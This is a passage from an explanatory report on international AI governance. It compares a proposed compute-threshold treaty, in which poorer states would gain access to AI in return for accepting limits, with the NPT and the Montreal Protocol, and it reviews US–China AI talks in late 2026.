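Since every country would gain from a lower risk of disaster, whether it joined or not, the choice concerns what else the parties offer.

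Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most governments will reject binding limits unless they also get access to AI. The paper, from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. It proposes binding rules only for models that exceed about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations and also show exceptional abilities. In return, poorer countries would get shared regional data centres, help in adapting open models to their languages and needs, and money to train engineers.

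This bargain is modelled on the NPT, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher warns that many developing countries think the help never properly arrived, so an AI version would have to provide it early. The help also must not undermine the limit. Giving a regional data centre with 50,000 H100s to states that had not joined would put an outsider above the ceiling that allows a year's warning. Access to a supervised data centre in a member state would be safer, but governments worried about depending on foreign computers would like it less.

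The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined restraint with trade bans and a coverage threshold for taking effect. Article 16 required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

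Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from outsiders within a year. Parties later also banned exports to outsiders and imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. These bans gave the coverage rule a second use, because once the countries with most of the consumption had joined, a chemical company outside lost most of its customers and an outside country that relied on imports lost most of its suppliers. The parties could exempt an outsider that met the protocol's standards without joining, a provision that would suit Taiwan in an AI agreement.

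Money also helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries that consumed little of the controlled chemicals had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

A two-thirds threshold might not be enough for AI, even if the parties also banned trade with outsiders. A tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals does about the same damage whoever releases it, so the harm from outsiders was roughly proportional to their share, as it is with tariffs, and the ozone layer could tolerate a few late joiners. AI has a largest-outsider problem because a frontier model needs a minimum number of chips, and a state that has them can do serious harm even if everyone else complies.

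Trade bans could still stop such a state from getting the chips, but they are less reliable as punishment. Chemical companies wanted customers, but a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage may not care whether it can sell AI services abroad. North Korea withdrew from the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A ban on AI services from particular countries would also discriminate among WTO members, so parties would probably have to defend it under the WTO's exceptions for security or for protecting human life.

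### The US–China talks after November 2026

Almost all of these plans depend on an understanding between the United States and China, and the two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

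Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

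These public accounts contain no mention of a limit on training, inspections or a plan for other countries. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure communication channels and confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them. The two governments would also begin to warn each other before large training runs, well before either accepted a limit on them. So far, they have announced a channel for incidents but have not published a joint declaration.
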